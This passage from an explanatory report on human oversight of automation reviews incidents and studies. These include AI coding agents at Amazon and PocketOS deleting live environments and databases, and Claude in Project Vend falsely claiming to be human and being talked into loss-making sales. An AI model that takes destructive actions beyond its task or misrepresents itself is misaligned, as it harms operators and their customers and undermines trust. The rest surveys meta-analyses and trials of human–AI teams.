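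Sellers also had private information. Suppose ten houses are each worth $300,000, and the software values five $20,000 too high and five $20,000 too low, so its estimates are right on average. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only the high offers, the company buys five houses and overpays for all of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that only about 10% of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offers, so this kind of selection could have been substantial. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it contributed to the losses.

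An analyst checking one offer at a time would have struggled to detect the problem, because the true resale price would not be known for months. The growing stock of unsold houses was an earlier warning. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 6,648 more houses than it sold. Executives could see that total and had the power to stop buying, but they had also set the target.

### Agents that deleted live systems

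An AI agent can do damage much faster. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro work on a system that shows customers what they are spending. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people. The report does not name the underlying model.

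Kiro normally asks the engineer for authorisation before it acts. But employees told the newspaper that the agent had the same permissions as its operator, and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, although they normally would.

Amazon blames "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

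Both explanations can be true. The permissions determined how much damage a bad decision could do, but they don't explain why the agent deleted the environment. Amazon's response limits the damage from future bad decisions, but it doesn't show whether the agent is now less likely to make them.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the report of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company was therefore denying that the incident involved AWS, not that it had occurred.

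In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry records that the agent had been working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, posting as lifeof_jer, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the database.

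The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. The human overseer, like the agent, therefore lacked an important fact, and PocketOS could not have decided sensibly how closely to watch the agent without knowing what it could do.

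The founder blamed both vendors. Railway, which hosted the database, gives its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). It says the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, and that agents often distinguish poorly between live and test systems. But Railway also accepts that its design made it too easy to create a token with excessive access. Its website delayed deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, while the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately.

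Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. An overseer cannot reliably notice and stop a deletion within nine seconds, but the delay gives them two days to notice and reverse it. This raises the chance that an intervention works (*c* in the break-even calculation) from almost zero, even if the agent gets no better at recognising a live database.

The agent also wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. This shows it could state the rules afterwards, but it is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

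Newer models still make such mistakes. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the apparent loss of months of work. These cases cannot show whether the error rate is rising or falling, because nobody knows how many similar tasks agents complete safely.

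### Claude's shop

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces some of the instructions, which told Claude to make a profit by stocking popular products and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers and change prices.

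Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money and that employees talked Claude into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point Claude claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Claude had the customers' messages, so missing inputs do not fully explain the losses. Despite its instruction to make a profit, it either failed to recognise that some customers were teasing it or taking advantage of it, or gave this too little weight against their requests.

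The first trial is a poor test of oversight because Anthropic wanted to see how the model would cope. An owner who depended on the income would probably have stepped in over the discounts much sooner. Anthropic describes the shop as close to success in some ways.

In the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, but that the agent still made legal errors and people could still manipulate it. The models, tools and locations all changed between the two phases, so the improvement cannot be credited to better models alone. Profit is also an incomplete measure of success, because an agent can run a profitable shop and still agree to something illegal.

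### Limits and override in data-centre cooling

Google's data-centre cooling system shows how designers can combine automatic control with a usable override. In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was using neural networks to recommend cooling settings to operators. By 2018, the system was adjusting the settings itself. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible changes would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones that stayed within safety limits.

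The system discarded actions when its confidence in them was too low. The data centre's own control system checked the remaining instructions against the operators' limits before carrying them out. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rule-based control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

Cooling suits this arrangement because sensors measure most of what matters, engineers know which temperatures are dangerous, and the conventional controller is always available. Southwest's schedulers had no comparable fallback, because their manual method depended on information they had already lost.

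DeepMind later tested a similar approach in two commercial buildings and in 2022 reported energy savings of 9% and 13%. The results do not show how often operators took over or whether they were right to intervene. The case is therefore stronger evidence for the system's design than for how well people oversaw it.

### How operational harm differs from surgical and aviation harm

A surgeon cannot undo a cut to a bile duct, and the Lion Air pilots had only minutes to save their aircraft. Mistakes in operations are often easier to reverse, but the time available to do so varies enormously.

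| Case | Timescale | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deletion in nine seconds | Railway recovered the data |
| Amazon's cost-tracking service | 13 hours of disruption | Amazon restored the service |
| Southwest | More than a week | Refunds, but not missed holidays |
| Zillow | Several months | The company could resell the houses, often at a loss |

When harm is slow and reversible, an overseer has options that surgeons and pilots rarely have. A planner can pause the software, ask a colleague or try a change in one city first. But slow harm is also harder to notice. A single cancelled flight or expensive house purchase looks ordinary, so the person approving it may have no reason to object, even as the cancellations or purchases add up to a dangerous total.

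Someone therefore has to watch the totals and be willing to stop the system when they pass a limit. After its operations collapsed in December 2022, Southwest improved a dashboard that alerts managers when the operation approaches set thresholds. This puts managers over the loop, so they don't need to find the error in any particular crew assignment. The dashboard works only if its data is current, and outdated data was the problem during the collapse.

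These failures also harm people who have no control over the software. Southwest's passengers spent Christmas in airports, and PocketOS's customers needed their booking records to rent out cars. A company that counts only its own costs may decide that weak oversight costs it little.

### What company accounts leave out

Companies decide which details of an incident to publish, and they often have a product or reputation to protect. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway sells hosting for agents, and Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop. Admissions that go against a company's interests, such as Railway's about its tokens, are more convincing than its claims that others were at fault.

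Accounts of a failure can also change before the public sees them. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document about a series of outages originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before staff were due to discuss the document. In a separate statement, Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", but its description fits automation bias, since the tool did not detect that its source was out of date and the engineer did not check. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassing fact.

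Amazon's internal report on the Kiro outage is not public either, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon's public statement omits what the engineer asked the agent to do, whether the engineer saw the plan to delete the environment, and how long anyone had to stop it. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the overseer missed a warning or never received one.

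Like the TruDi reports, the accounts lack denominators. To judge whether Kiro makes outages more common, an outsider would need to know how many changes it has made to live systems, and how often engineers working without it cause outages on similar tasks with the same permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish the figures needed to check this.

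## Pooled results on human–AI performance and on ways to improve oversight

Human oversight can look valuable in one experiment and harmful in another, depending on the task and how often the tool is wrong. Meta-analyses combine many experiments to estimate the average effect and what changes it. Several now compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their results are clearer on how well people work with AI than on how to improve oversight.

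### Better than a person, or better than both

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

The researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

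The meta-analysis describes two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues that show how both results can be true. The two tasks had the same interface and the same AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people working with the AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but four points less accurate than the AI alone. In the bird task, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone.

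The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a tool should compare doctors with and without it, which *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues is the relevant question for clinical practice. But this comparison cannot show that the doctors make the tool safer. The hotel-review combination easily outperformed people alone, even though the people introduced more errors than they removed. To find out whether an overseer makes a tool safer, researchers have to compare the combination with the tool alone, as the break-even condition does. A combination that outperforms the better of the person alone and the tool alone passes both tests.

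The stricter test is slightly unfair to human–AI combinations because researchers choose the better performer after seeing the scores, so a lucky score can make the benchmark too high. This matters most when the person and the AI are about equally good.

### Where combinations gained and where they lost

The experiments behind this average had very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

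In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. This is plausible, but it rests on comparisons between different experiments, and the tasks people do well may differ from the others in other ways.

A better AI tool can make the overseer less useful without making the outcome worse. Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes therefore does not follow from the same result. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time, and an AI tool improves from 70% to 90%. If the accuracy of the two together rises from 80% to 86%, the combination goes from five points above the better of the two alone to four points below, but it makes six fewer errors in every 100 cases.

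The type of task also mattered. Human–AI combinations showed a loss in performance when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and a possible gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19, not statistically significant). Approving or rejecting an output is a choice between fixed options, so the first figure applies more closely to oversight.

Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In a preprint of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), the researchers say they do not think combining people and AI is a bad idea, but they see a need to find better ways of doing it.

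### Pooled results for newer AI

The loss may not be limited to older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But they have since found it again with generative AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with generative AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the difference was −0.20. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which supports the earlier tentative evidence for dividing the work.

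AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. Smaller experiments found larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The loss against the better performer showed no clear sign of this.

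Medical studies show a similar pattern. Peng Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI (abstract reproduced in Fitton, 2025). AI improved clinicians' performance, more for juniors than for seniors, but clinicians using AI rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits, but the studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

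There are still too few comparable studies of language models in medicine to give a reliable pooled result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies, of which only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way. Combining those two, they estimated that clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, but the interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is compatible with almost any effect, good or bad.

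### More automation and harder takeovers

These analyses mostly concern single decisions. In an older analysis, from 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined what happens when automation that has been doing a job stops working. They combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Most of the participants were students. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at one stage of a task or takes over later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

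Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau. Tau runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one ranking rises or falls as the other rises.

| As the degree of automation rises | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and a person takes over | −0.34 |
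| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

This is the lumberjack effect that Endsley cites, and it was strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The −0.90 comes from very few experiments, since not all six tested a failure. But it suggests that a surgical overlay that marks the bile duct may leave the surgeon better prepared for a failure than one that shows where to cut.

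The failures in these takeover tests were complete breakdowns, which people could hardly miss. A tool that keeps working but gives a wrong answer poses a different problem. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider fundamentally different from simple systems. The analysis is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it would be in a cockpit or an operating theatre.

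### Recording one's own judgement first

In Liu and colleagues' 52 studies, clinicians benefited more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from judging the case first, even though making people commit to an answer first is an obvious defence against automation bias. In the thyroid ultrasound study, where operators judged first, seeing the AI's assessment hardly changed their accuracy.

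Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's answer can help or hurt, because people who hold on to their first answer resist good advice as well as bad. Suppose doctors who see the AI's answer along with the case are right 95% of the time when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong, while doctors who judge first are right 90% and 50% of the time, respectively. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, seeing both together gives higher overall accuracy, 91% against 88%. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, judging first is better, 82% against 80%. The best order therefore depends on the tool's error rate where people use it, which may be higher than in published tests.

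Recording the doctor's first judgement also lets a hospital count how often the tool changes a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it does the reverse. Without that record, the hospital cannot tell whether a doctor who agrees with the AI reached the same conclusion independently or deferred to it.

### Tools that abstain

A tool could instead withhold its output when its confidence is low. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one standard measure of accuracy, the AI alone did better than 78% of them. Yet AI assistance did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Assistance helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

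Rajpurkar proposes that AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure. This would remove the advice that did harm. But it works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and in the SAGES competition the most accurate model was not among those whose confidence best matched their accuracy. A tool that has no input for a patient's adhesions can also be confident and wrong.

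Handing unfamiliar cases to people helps only if they handle those cases better than the AI does. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study that tested human–AI teams on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike the AI's training data. The teams did no better than the AI alone.

### Explanations, and feedback on results

AI explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but the comparison was between different experiments, so it does not show that the explanations caused the larger gain.

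Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason for the disagreement. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was also a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

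When people received explanations but no feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better performer alone (*g* = −0.31). Combinations tended to do better than that performer when people received both explanations and feedback (*g* = 0.3), but this estimate is based on only 24 results and its interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people received feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

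Feedback plausibly helps people use explanations, because an explanation can sound convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, and feedback teaches people which explanations to distrust. This suggests that the average results understate how well overseers do when they use one tool for years. But many overseers get feedback late or never. For example, a radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, and a planner who rejects a schedule never finds out how it would have worked.

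### Training on real failures

Where natural feedback is slow, an organisation can collect known failures and have people practise on them. The best evidence comes from the coding-agent experiment, in which participants fixed silent defects nearly twice as often after seeing how their first solutions had performed. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice alone may account for part of the gain.

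General instruction about AI seems to be less effective than learning from one's own mistakes, as the programmers did on the kind of task they were about to repeat. The physicians who had 20 hours of training on language models still followed planted errors. However, the two studies differ too much to compare directly.

The failures used in training also need to resemble real ones. A crew that had practised only the simplified fault in Boeing's 737 MAX tests would not have been ready for the real fault. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis trained participants on automation failures, so the takeover problems it found might be smaller in people with such training.

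### A second reader in Swedish breast screening

Independent checks don't rely on one person's vigilance. On the redesigned 737 MAX, software compares readings from two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. In medicine, the check is often a second person. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of the second reader's job.

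In one half of the trial, a commercial AI tool scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. In the other half of the trial, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

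The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These include the cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
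|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on interval cancers, and it narrowly did so. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so chance could easily explain the difference. Headlines about a 12% cut in interval cancers therefore overstate the result.

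The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Still, finding a cancer two years earlier can matter a great deal to the patient. The AI group also had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers, although the researchers present this as a descriptive finding, not a tested one.

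MASAI is still the strongest evidence that a human–AI arrangement can work in routine care. The trial was very large, included real cancers at their natural frequency, and followed participants for two years. The AI determined how much human attention each examination received, and a radiologist still read every one. This kind of division of labour did better in the pooled results.

But under this design, if the AI gives an unusual cancer a low score, the cancer is not flagged and the second radiologist who might have seen it does not read the scan. The trial found no sign that this made screening worse overall. A programme with different scanners or patients would have to check its own interval cancers, and would wait about two years for the first reliable figures.

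### Lower workload

AI-supported screening reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes another randomised study, in which people working with AI matched the accuracy of a manual search through patients' records for a cancer trial, in much less time. Both results show that AI can save work without a loss of accuracy, but neither study tested whether people catch more of a tool's errors when they have fewer cases to check.

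There is some reason to expect that they would. In the coding-agent experiment, participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught a silent defect as on those where they missed one. But they may have taken longer because they had found something to fix.

An employer may also use the saved time for other work. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the MASAI researchers see staff shortages as a particular reason to adopt AI. A clinic that responds to a shortage by giving each radiologist more women to screen will lose any benefit from a lighter workload.

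Too little work can be as bad for oversight as too much. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings on drivers who supervise partly automated cars, including studies in which the drivers looked away from the road much more often. Reducing workload, for example by assigning fewer cases per hour, is therefore a better remedy for a hurried radiologist than for a pilot in cruise.

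### Regular manual practice

Bainbridge recommended a period of hands-on control in every shift, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The negative tau for performance after a failure shows that people who have left a task to automation struggle to resume it. The Polish colonoscopy study may show the same difficulty over a period of months. Neither result shows that practice would have prevented this difficulty.

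Pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator study had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis than with manual control. This suggests that overseers should practise the skills that fade, such as diagnosis, which flying by hand in good weather would not necessarily exercise. A better test of this remedy would randomly assign overseers to regular practice at diagnosing faults, then measure how they handled an unexpected fault several months later.

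### The case for taking people out of routine decisions

All these remedies rely on a person to keep checking individual outputs, which some writers argue is sometimes a mistake. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a professional body for medical-device regulation, gives the example of a machine-learning robot for eye surgery. The surgeon may be too slow and know too little about the robot's state to intervene safely at the right moment. The chapter suggests that the most effective supervision would then be continuous oversight and periodic reviews of results, for single patients or groups of patients.

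The pooled losses support this argument where the AI outperforms people, and so do the Zalando experiments in which blocking the least promising overrides raised profit. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* is a small recent example. On five cases, physicians alone scored an average of 28.97, a language model alone 33.80, and physicians with the model 33.62. Adding physicians did not raise the model's average score, and the combined scores varied more than the model's own.

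In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) agree that vigilance is an unreliable safeguard, but they suggest designs that would support it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for clinicians to work with a language model, likewise treats poor collaboration as a problem that better design can solve. If doctors ignore good advice, a hospital can change how and when they receive it before deciding to remove doctors from the process.

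People who no longer approve each decision can still limit what the system may do, stop it and change it. Google's cooling system works this way. Where the law requires effective human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act will for high-risk AI, a company would have to show that this arrangement meets the requirement.

The main objection is that average accuracy is a poor measure of performance in rare, unfamiliar cases. Suppose ten of 1,000 operations are unusual. A machine makes the right decision in 980 of the 990 ordinary operations and two of the unusual ones, while a surgeon does so in 940 of the ordinary ones and seven of the unusual ones. The machine is more accurate overall, at 98.2% against 94.7%, but the surgeon does much better in the unusual operations. If mistakes in those are the ones that kill patients, the surgeon may be the safer choice. A study of 100 operations would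 include about one unusual case, too few to show the difference.

This objection holds only if people do better on unfamiliar cases. The nurse who knows about a patient's adhesions does, but the Air France crew and the teams in the 2021 study did not. Whether to keep a person in routine decisions therefore depends on whether that person has information or skills that the machine lacks and can recognise the cases that call for them.

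Reviewing results afterwards also works slowly when failures are rare. If a robot makes a particular serious error once in 1,000 operations, a hospital that performs 200 a month will wait about five months on average for it to first occur. The review may protect later patients but cannot help the first, so for irreversible harm the limits have to be in place before the robot starts.
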